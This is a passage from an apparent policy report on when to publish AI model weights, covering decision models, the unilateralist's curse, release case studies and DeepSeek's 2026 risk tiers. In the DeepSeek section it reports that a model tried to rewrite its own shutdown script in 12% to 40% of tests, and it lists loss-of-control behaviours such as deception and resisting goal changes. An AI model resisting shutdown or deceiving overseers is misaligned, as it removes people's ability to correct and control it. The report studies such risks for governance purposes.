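The formula compares only two of the three choices, however. Traeger (2013), in *What’s the Option?*, sets out decision rules that also allow for never going ahead, which in this model is worth zero. Releasing now is worth more than zero only if *H*/*b* is below 2/*p*, or 40. With a test that detects half of dangerous models, the threshold of 41 is therefore irrelevant, because at a ratio between 40 and 41 releasing now is better than waiting but worse than never releasing at all. These are the best choices when *p* is 5%:

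| Dangerous models the test detects | Releasing now beats waiting if *H*/*b* is below | Best of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | Release now below 21; wait above it |
| 80% | 26 | Release now below 26; wait from 26 to 96; never release above 96 |
| Half | 41 | Release now below 40; never release above it |
| None | No limit | Release now below 40; never release above it |

The developer can accept a ratio of up to 40 if the test is useless or there is no test, but only up to 21 if a perfect test is available. At a ratio of 21, the expected benefits of releasing now are about 1.9 times the expected harm. This is close to McDonald and Siegel's factor of two, although they used a different model and the agreement is partly luck.

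The table also shows that delay is useful only with a reasonably good test. If the test detects no more than 1/(2 − *p*) of dangerous models, which is about 51% here, waiting is not the best choice for any size of harm, and the developer should either release the model now or not release it at all.

That strict requirement comes partly from assuming that testing takes up half of the model's useful life. If the model is useful for *T* periods and testing takes one of them, the threshold becomes 1/(*ps*) + *T* − 1. For a model that stays useful for 24 months and a one-month test that detects 80% of dangerous models, the threshold is 48 months of benefit, or twice the model's total benefit. In the two-period version it was 26 periods, or 13 times the total. A quick test is therefore worth waiting for at much lower levels of possible harm. It can also be much less accurate, because a one-month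 test that detected only 5% of dangerous models would still be worth running for some sizes of harm.

False alarms reduce the value of waiting. Suppose *b* is 1, *H* is 30, *p* is 5% and *s* is 80%. Without false alarms, releasing now is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.66. But if the test wrongly flagged more than about 17% of safe models, and the developer never released them, waiting would be worth less than releasing now.

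"Option value" has two meanings in the economics literature, and the same numbers can illustrate both. Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. It is 0.66 here because a developer that waited without a test would do best never to release. Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, which is 0.66 minus 0.50, or 0.16. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were equivalent. Traeger, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that they differ but lead to the same decision when the analyst uses each correctly. Adding an option value to a calculation that already allows for learning counts the same gain twice.

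### Information that only release can bring

The test in this model runs while the weights are still private. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, people get the information only by taking the irreversible step. In their example, a company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Dependent learning strengthens the case for acting early. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that irreversibility can then stop being a reason to wait, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

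Developers can learn some facts about open weights only after release. Laboratory tests cannot show how many criminals will choose to use a model, or what thousands of programmers will build with it. Since the developer cannot take the weights back, this information can help only with decisions about the next model.

Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development people need before they learn anything. An oil company can learn from a single exploratory well. A developer can similarly publish a smaller, weaker model first, watch how people use it and apply what it learns to the stronger one, though it cannot learn by publishing only part of a model's weights. If the smaller release teaches the developer enough, dependent learning is no reason to rush the stronger model's release.

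Fisher and Hanemann thought that research could usually resolve uncertainty about environmental costs without development, but that resolving uncertainty about economic benefits was more likely to require development. The same is probably true of releasing model weights openly. Testers can learn a good deal about a model's hacking skill in private, but it is hard to find out how useful the model is to a small clinic or a distant university until people there have it.

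### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often defend a release by saying that someone else would soon publish an equally capable model. If this is true, the release adds less harm than it seems to, but also less benefit, since users would soon have had the other model.

Suppose a rival's model would replace 80% of both the benefit and the harm. Releasing now then adds 0.10 instead of 0.50, and waiting adds 0.132 instead of 0.66. Waiting is still better by the same proportion, because multiplying *b* and *H* by the same number leaves *H*/*b* unchanged.

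Smaller stakes matter when the developer has costs that stay the same whatever its rivals do. A test that costs 0.05 is worth running when waiting is better than releasing by 0.16, but not when it is better by only 0.032. A company's profit from being first also grows relative to the public stakes, so the replacement argument is most tempting to developers with a private reason to release.

The better choice changes only if the rival's model replaces benefit and harm at different rates:

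| Benefit replaced | Harm replaced | Resulting *H*/*b* | Better choice (threshold 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30 | Wait |
| 80% | 80% | 30 | Wait |
| 20% | 50% | 18.75 | Release now |
| 50% | 20% | 48 | Wait |

Whether attackers or defenders are more likely to find a substitute for the model depends on who the attackers are. Under the rates Commey assumed, about 61% of sophisticated adversaries would find one within a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders and hardly any opportunistic attackers. If the main worry is state agencies, more of the harm than of the benefit would occur anyway through a rival model, which supports releasing now. If the main worry is unskilled people who use whatever is easiest to get, the same argument supports waiting, because defenders are much more likely than these attackers to find another tool.

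Timing can also make the two rates differ. Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equal model at the start of the second period. Releasing now adds one period of benefit, worth 1. The harm would happen either way, but waiting would give people one more period to prepare for it. If the extra preparation would prevent a share *g* of the harm, releasing now adds harm of 0.05 × 30 × *g*, or 1.5*g*. Waiting is better only if the preparation would prevent more than two-thirds of the harm. That is plausible for a software company that can patch its own service in weeks, but much less so for a hospital with old equipment.

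The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is certain to release. If the rival has a 50% chance of releasing, the developer should average the results with and without the rival's model. The rival may also change its plans. A developer that finds a serious danger and warns its competitors might stop several releases. The calculation above omits this possible benefit of waiting.

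### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can release similar models, the public's safety depends on the least cautious of them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. A harmful step happens if even one member mistakenly thinks it is beneficial.

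Bostrom and colleagues give an example of information that nobody could take back once it was published. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was helping to fuel the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake. In another example, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought them there in 1859 for hunting. They are more critical of him than of the magazine's staff.

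Suppose ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore about 65%. For *N* developers with an error rate *q*, it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The chance is 19% with two developers, 41% with five, and 88% with 20. The problem arises even if every developer is careful and acts for the common good, and commercial pressure to release would make it worse.

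Mistakes in the cautious direction do not accumulate this way. If the models are safe and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly holding its model back, someone will almost certainly release one. Developers as a group therefore release nearly every safe capability and far too many dangerous ones.

The 65% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. They use many of the same public tests and read the same research, so a flaw in a popular test could mislead all of them. If they all made the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10%. If independent and identical judgements were equally likely, the chance would be about 38%. Shared errors reduce the curse, but they also make agreement among ten developers weaker evidence that a model is safe.

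One remedy is for each developer to be stricter. To bring the group's chance of a mistaken release back down to 10%, each of the ten would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. In one version of their model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. Each person should require an estimate of at least 0.54 in a group of two, and at least 1 in a group of four.

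A developer can learn about the risk of releasing its model from rivals' decisions to withhold theirs. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test clears 10% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. A model that the test clears has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to about 32% if two rivals independently ran equally good tests on equivalent models and found danger, and to about 81% if three did. But the developer has to know why its rivals held back. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so its decision is weak evidence about safety unless it also publishes its test results.

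Developers could also share their evidence and decide together. If the ten released only when at least six judged the capability safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming independent errors. Requiring unanimous consent would reverse the curse, because any one developer could block a safe model. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one would block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example.

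Scientists have made such a collective decision before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. An agreement among AI developers would be harder to reach and keep because they are competing companies in several countries. National laws would not fully solve the problem either, since the country that viewed a release most favourably would be the most likely to allow it.

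A vote among developers has its own biases, because it would include those most enthusiastic about a capability and exclude organisations that considered it too dangerous to build. The people who would suffer most from a mistake might also have no say, and a developer that lost the vote could ignore the result.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and most colleagues of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on this concession by arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform, including punishment and lost careers, so a general rule of deference would hold back progress further. It makes an exception for areas such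 as weapons technology, but says that the possible harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor factor.

This is a good argument against applying the principle to every new idea. It is less convincing for the weights of a model that might help people make weapons, because well-informed people disagree about how dangerous such models are, and that disagreement produces the curse. Developers can also defer without staying silent. One reader of the essay suggested the compromise "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", under which a developer can argue publicly that its rivals are too cautious but still wait for their evidence before publishing the weights.

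### Lost opportunities and uncertain inputs

The two-period model treats waiting as fully reversible, apart from the benefit lost in the first period. In practice, some losses can be permanent. While open developers wait, businesses may build their products around closed services, and switching later may be expensive. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity.

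If waiting also causes a lasting loss *E*, the threshold for releasing now becomes (1 + *ps* + *E*/*b*)/(*ps*). In the running example, waiting is better by only 0.16, so a lasting loss greater than 16% of one period's benefit would make releasing now better. If *E* equaled one period's benefit, the threshold would rise from 26 to 51.

The size of this loss depends on how many developers wait and for how long. If one developer spends a month on tests, the delay probably does little to entrench closed companies, especially if users can already download several good open models. A rule that kept every capable model closed for three years could change the whole market, so the entrenchment argument is much stronger against long, general restrictions than against a short delay to a single release.

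Another difficulty is that *p* and *H* are guesses. With a harm of 30 and a test that detects 80% of dangerous models, waiting is better than releasing now only if *p* is above about 4.3%. Nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 5% chance, particularly when *p* depends on forecasts of what people will be able to do with the weights later.

Errors in estimating *p* matter less near the threshold, because the two choices are then almost equally good. If *p* is actually 4%, waiting is only about 0.07 worse than releasing now. Larger errors matter much more, and not equally in both directions. If *p* is 1%, waiting is about 0.77 worse than releasing now. If it is 20%, releasing now does 4 units of net harm, while waiting does about 0.4. A developer does not need to know *p* exactly. If it considers 1% and 9% equally likely, it should use their average, 5%, rather than the more comfortable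 estimate, because the values of both choices change linearly with *p*.

The test's detection rate may be the hardest input to estimate because developers may never learn about the dangers their tests missed. One partial check is to give testers models that someone has secretly trained to be dangerous and count how many they identify, though these planted dangers may be easier to find than natural ones.

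Even a small chance of an extreme *H* can dominate the calculation. Suppose the developer thinks a dangerous model would almost certainly cause harm of 30, but sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the harm would be a million. The expected harm from a dangerous model rises to about 1,030. With the 80% test, waiting is now worth about −9.3, so the developer should never release the weights.

Enormous but unlikely benefits can dominate the calculation too. Someone who believes that open weights have a small chance of preventing a permanent dictatorship could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any release. It therefore helps to calculate the result with and without the extreme cases on both sides. If the answer changes, the developer should say so and defend the extreme case by describing how it would happen and what evidence would make it more or less likely.

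### Four decision rules on the same numbers

People who distrust these estimates sometimes prefer a rule that relies on them less. The following table gives the outcome of each choice in the running example, where *b* is 1, *H* is 30, *p* is 5% and the test detects 80% of dangerous models:

| Choice | Safe model (95%) | Dangerous, and the test would detect it (4%) | Dangerous, and the test would miss it (1%) | Expected value |
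|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | −28 | −28 | 0.50 |
| Wait and test | 1 | 0 | −29 | 0.66 |
| Keep closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each option, a developer that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total, which here is to wait and test.

A strict form of precaution compares only the worst outcomes. The worst result of keeping the weights closed is 0, so the developer keeps them closed. This rule needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody has good ones, but it produces odd results. It ranks releasing now slightly above waiting, −28 against −29, because it ignores the 80% chance that the test detects the danger and considers only the case where the test misses it. In that case, the developer who waits causes the same harm and gets one less period of benefit. *A Non-Bayesian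 Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies this rule, which economists call max-min, to irreversible choices under total uncertainty. Its results resemble those of the standard theory, but with important quantitative differences.

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same situation. If the model is safe, keeping it closed has a regret of 2, because the developer misses two periods of benefit. The largest possible regret is 28 for releasing now, 29 for waiting and 2 for keeping the weights closed, so the developer again keeps them closed. Unlike under strict precaution, a missed benefit counts as a loss under this rule. With a perfect test, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, 1. The developer would then release now only if the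 harm were less than three times one period's benefit, compared with up to 21 times under expected value.

The fourth rule is to use a fixed safety threshold, such as releasing a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 2%. Here that chance starts at 5%, so the developer has to wait. A clear result from the 80% test lowers it to 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%, and the developer releases the weights. With a 1% threshold, the developer would keep the weights closed after the same result.

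| Rule | *H* = 30, 80% test | *H* = 30, perfect test | *H* = 10, 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Wait and test | Wait and test | Release now |
| Best worst case | Keep closed | Wait and test | Keep closed |
| Smallest maximum regret | Keep closed | Wait and test | Keep closed |
| Chance of danger below 2% | Wait and test | Wait and test | Wait and test |
| Chance of danger below 1% | Keep closed | Wait and test | Keep closed |

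Every rule leads to waiting if the test is perfect. The rules lead to different choices when the test can miss a danger, so a better test would settle more disagreements than a better argument about which rule to use. Only the expected-value rule leads to a different choice when the harm falls from 30 to 10, which is a weakness unless the developer has a reasonable estimate of the harm, in which case it is a strength.

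A developer can announce a fixed threshold before it knows how a model will perform, and outsiders can later check whether the developer followed it. The table leaves out this practical advantage. A developer that recalculates expected value for every release can adjust *p* or *H* slightly until the result supports the decision it prefers. The capability thresholds that frontier developers use have the same advantage as other fixed thresholds, though they are based on what a model can do rather than on a probability.

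But setting a threshold still requires a judgement about harm and benefit. In the second period, releasing the weights is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of danger is below *b*/*H*. A 2% limit therefore suits a harm 50 times the remaining benefit, and a 1% limit suits a harm 100 times that benefit. For the harm of 30 in this example, the limit would be about 3.3%. Anyone who proposes a limit can be asked what ratio of harm to benefit they assumed.

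## Choosing between immediate, delayed and restricted release

A developer that decides to wait still has to choose what to do with its model in the meantime. It can publish a weaker version first, give a few organisations access, or announce a release date and test until then. Developers have used all three approaches since 2019, withholding models from the public for between a week and several months.

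### Smaller versions first: GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version and withheld the larger ones, along with the training data and training code. It released the larger versions in steps over the next nine months.

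| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news articles. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model by training it further on their own material. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model.

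Others had already shortened the delay. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore waited about six months for a model like the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy but decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and others. Because Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, his decision did not keep such a model from the public, a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse.

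The feared flood of machine-written propaganda was not visible in 2019. Delaying the full GPT-2 model probably did little to prevent it, since a copy was public for more than two months before the original and caused no obvious harm either. The delay was more useful for gathering evidence, because OpenAI could study each version before publishing the next. This works if danger rises gradually with model size. But a small version of a current model might lack the skill that makes the largest one dangerous, so releasing it without harm would reveal little about the risk of releasing the largest.

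### Vetted users only: LLaMA and Mythos

Meta tried a restricted download in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A vetted download might therefore suit a handful of laboratories with good security but would be a poor way to reach thousands of defenders.

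Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's hacking skill too dangerous for general release. It kept the weights on its own computers and offered hosted access through Project Glasswing. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

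This head start lasted a little under five months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and in Anthropic's own tests that model built almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, came out in June and kept its lead for about as long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in early November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on simulated networks. These are only two cases, but they fit the usual lag of four to seven months. They suggest that a developer can't count on restricted access to keep a capability scarce for a year.

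Defenders used the time mostly to find flaws. By mid-year, VulnCheck counted public catalogue entries for only about one in 180 of Glasswing's findings. This ratio understates the repairs, because software makers fix some flaws without a catalogue entry and delay publishing others until users have updated. Some of the findings may also have been duplicates or mistakes. Even so, another month of exclusive access would probably have done more good if the partners had spent it repairing flaws rather than searching for more.

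The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access in April. Access was uneven too, with American organisations the first to regain Mythos 5 after the export controls in June. A hospital in Brazil could still benefit when a partner fixed software that the hospital also used, but nobody was using Mythos to check programs that only Brazilian hospitals run.

### Two weeks of notice: GLM-5.3

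Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks while its partners tested the model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, criticised the release. He had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but it is reasonable to ask whether such a short delay could help anyone.

A two-week delay before release could help a few defenders, mainly companies that can search and patch their own online services within days. Most organisations need longer. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

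Defenders also can't work out what to fix from advance notice alone. They knew in mid-August that a model with strong hacking skills was coming, but not which flaws it would find in their systems. Defenders with access to the best closed models had been able to look for such flaws since the spring, and Z.ai's delay gave them about a tenth more time to prepare.

Two weeks is more useful for testing. It is long enough to run hacking tests like those the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3, and perhaps to find something bad enough to cancel a release. It is too short for a laboratory trial in biology, and probably too short for a serious attempt to make the model more dangerous through further training.

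But Z.ai had promised to publish the weights before its partners finished testing, which made it harder to act on a bad result. It could have kept the same two-week schedule and announced which results would stop the release. This would have had no downside for Z.ai if the model passed, and outsiders could have judged whether the tests mattered to the decision.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

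DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1 and V4-Pro, has since tried to set such conditions in advance. On December 3 it published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risks. The fullest account is 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidx. The policy's status is uncertain, however. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by the next day, so the article relied on copies that users had saved.

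DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to open weights, which it credits with speeding up research, letting outsiders inspect models and letting users keep their data under local control. It wants to manage the risks of open release without treating openness itself as a risk. The policy covers four areas:

| Risk area | What DeepSeek includes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attacks on a large scale |
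| Chemical and biological risk | Making weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuading or deceiving large populations or people who make major decisions |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model |

Loss of control is the broadest of these. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking and the independent creation of other AI systems.

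In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The question about tendencies matters most for loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. A lack of inclination is less reassuring when the weights are open, because people who download the model can train it to have different inclinations.

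Because the available safeguards depend on the release channel, DeepSeek assesses hosted access and open release separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before an open release, it also tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published its results on November 25. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, so tests of the hosted service alone would have missed most of that behaviour.

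DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of leading models available to the public only through a controlled interface. It makes the comparison separately for each risk area, so a model with an unremarkable overall score can still face strict conditions because of one dangerous skill.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
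|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without hosted filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek documents it internally; committee approval also required |

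For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that still work after release. That seems right, since it favours careful filtering of training data over a hosted filter that downloaders never receive.

DeepSeek's evaluators also estimate the risk, recording how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk the release adds, and how much it contributes to the accumulated total. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three alternatives: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability.

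DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. This is better than letting the product team assess its own model, but everyone with a vote still seems to work for the company, which gains from releasing the model. The committee's make-up does not resolve 刘's doubt that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with business.

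### How the tiers move

Comparing a model with its rivals is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk. It also means DeepSeek does not have to define how much hacking skill is too much, which nobody can yet do precisely. The drawback is that a model can drop to a lower tier when its rivals improve, even if it has not become any safer.

The hacking scores from 2026 show how quickly this can happen. If DeepSeek had used ExploitBench alone to decide the tiers of two hypothetical models that scored 30% and 50%, neither would have reached L3, because the best closed models scored between 76% and 78% in the summer.

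| Date in 2026 | Strongest open-weight model and its score | Tier of a model scoring 30% | Tier of a model scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2, 24% | L2 | L2 |
| Early August | Kimi K3, 32% | L1 | L2 |
| September | GLM-5.3, 54% | L1 | L1 |

In June, the model scoring 50% would have scored more than twice as high on this test as any model the public could download, and DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and its committee's approval to publish it. Three months later, an ordinary evaluation would have been enough, because a stronger model had since become public and the release would have added less risk. But hospitals and power companies had had only three more months to prepare, and the total risk had risen.

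Several developers with the same policy could push each other to release increasingly capable models, because each release that surpassed the best open model could lower the tier of everyone else's next one. A less careful developer could also lower the tier of other developers' models. For example, if a company with no policy published a very dangerous model, slightly weaker models from DeepSeek would fall into L1.

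The result also depends on which test is used to measure a risk area. By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 would have been in L2 on ExploitBench but in L3 on CyberGym. DeepSeek could have published the same model with its committee's approval at L2, but would have had to document a safety margin at L3. A cautious evaluator would use the higher tier whenever two credible tests disagree or the difference between two models is too small to distinguish from chance.

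To recognise an L3 model, DeepSeek has to know how capable the leading closed models are, but American companies restrict their strongest models to vetted partners, which are unlikely to include a Chinese rival. DeepSeek would have to rely on published scores or on the weaker public versions. Using the weaker versions as the benchmark would make the policy stricter, since they are easier to match.

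### Whether the red lines supply a fixed limit

Tiers that can change need a fixed limit, and DeepSeek's red lines partly provide one. The company takes them from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory applied version 1.0, defines red lines as intolerable thresholds and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. DeepSeek has five categories of red line across its four risk areas. Each depends on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capabilities that enable the harm.

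None of these depends on how good other models are. If a model could enable an intolerable attack, it would cross the red line even if ten other models could do the same. The red line can still shift when society's defences improve, which is reasonable because the same model is then less dangerous.

However, DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis for L2 and L3 but not for L1, so the fixed limit stops applying when a rival's release moves a model into the lowest tier. The general rule against releases with unacceptable risk or the record of accumulated risk might still catch such a model, but only if evaluators noticed a problem during an ordinary review. Requiring the red-line analysis at every tier would close this gap with fairly little extra work, because the analysis would be short for most weak models.

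The red lines are also hard for outsiders to check. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. 程 asks how anyone would quantify that margin. DeepSeek could name in advance, for each area, a test result that would rule out release. For hacking, it could commit to not publishing any model that completes AISI's simulated 32-step attack in more than two of ten attempts. This limit would have allowed Kimi K3 and stopped the two strongest closed models. It would be crude, and Anthropic's experience shows that a model can pass a test without anyone knowing what the result means, but outsiders could tell when DeepSeek had broken its own rule.

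DeepSeek promises that each model card will include a statement that the company completed the evaluation, the risk areas it covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release. Readers should then be able to see which tier DeepSeek thought the model belonged to, though perhaps not how close the model came to a red line.

The test without hosted filters also has a limitation. As 赵 and ChinaTechNews describe it, DeepSeek switches off the protections around the model, which imitates someone who downloads the weights and runs them but not someone who trains the model to drop its refusals or become better at hacking. OpenAI did this kind of training on gpt-oss before release. For an L3 model in particular, a margin measured without further training could disappear within weeks of publication.

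### Other proposals from 2026

Tse and colleagues also base precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. Their framework is stricter than DeepSeek's policy because it accounts for further training by well-resourced outsiders and calls for an outside audit of the most capable models. DeepSeek's policy has the advantage of also comparing models with the strongest open one, which gives a better idea of what a release would newly make available.

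*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists the powers a host has, and these suggest an order for any staged release. A developer can first give vetted users hosted access, then open that access to the public, and go back a step if something goes wrong. The strictest check should come before anyone first downloads the weights, even under restrictions, rather than before their public release.

Commey finds that no release policy is best under all assumptions, which is a reason not to use the same sequence of release stages for every model. Developers might keep a model hosted for a long time if its main danger is that it helps unskilled criminals, but release its weights sooner if it mostly adds to what state agencies can already do.

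观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer. Before relying on this safeguard, they should test whether people who download the weights could restore that ability.

None of these proposals resolves the case where a developer finds a model too dangerous to publish but an equally capable open model is already available. Withholding the model would protect few people and give up the benefits of release, but publishing it would still add to the accumulated risk and make the next such release easier to justify. DeepSeek's tiers favour publication in this case while its red lines favour withholding, so the policy would be clearer if the red lines explicitly took priority.

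### What remains possible after release

A developer can still learn from a release it can't reverse. DeepSeek says it will follow public reports and research about its published models and accept reports of problems through a contact address. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports for the whole industry. These methods will catch well-documented failures but miss many crimes committed with private copies. A developer should therefore decide before release which kinds of indirect evidence to watch for, such as a sudden rise in attacks that use newly published fixes.

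After a model's weights are released, hosting companies have more control over its use than its developer does. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a host, which can monitor use, add filters and ban customers, much as a closed developer can. Developers could share their safety tests and filters with hosts on the day of release. Determined attackers would move to a host that doesn't check, or run the model on their own machines, but casual misuse would become harder. Removing dangerous versions from download sites has a similar effect.

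Corrected weights help users who want a safer model. A developer can encourage them to switch by explaining the flaw and making the new version a direct replacement. The explanation may also help attackers, who can keep using the old version and now know its flaw. DeepSeek also lists licence terms against harmful use among its measures, but these will do little to deter criminals.

Fixing other people's software usually does more good than fixing the model. If testers find that new weights can exploit a type of flaw, they can warn the makers of affected programs and help them get updates to users. This has to happen quickly, because attackers can use the same weights to turn published fixes into working attacks. Warnings help more before release than after, so a developer that plans a delay could use the time to give them.

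The developer has full control only over its next release. It can say in advance that it will move that release to a stricter tier if someone uses the current model in a serious attack or if outsiders make the model much more dangerous. This policy would use DeepSeek's record of accumulated risk and give the company a reason to look for evidence of either event. It would not help people the current model had already harmed, or stop others from continuing to modify the old weights.

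## Government rules for open models

A company can drop a policy like DeepSeek's at any time, so some governments have begun writing binding rules for developers. As of early December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States and China bans open weights as a category. They differ in what they require of developers before release and in how easily officials can tighten or loosen the rules as models improve.

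### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text in force in July 2026, lists four duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

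Developers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 allows all three, but Meta's restrictive Llama licence probably would not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this category includes the most advanced models at a given time and any others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Article 55, as quoted in the compliance guide *GPAI models*, requires developers of such models, open or closed, to test them adversarially,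 assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Developers do not need a regulator's approval to publish the weights.

Developers like computing thresholds because they can work out in advance whether a model will exceed them. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed for training by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and by the number of fragments in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights per fragment and trains on 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold. A model that uses 70 billion weights per fragment and trains on the same data needs about 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

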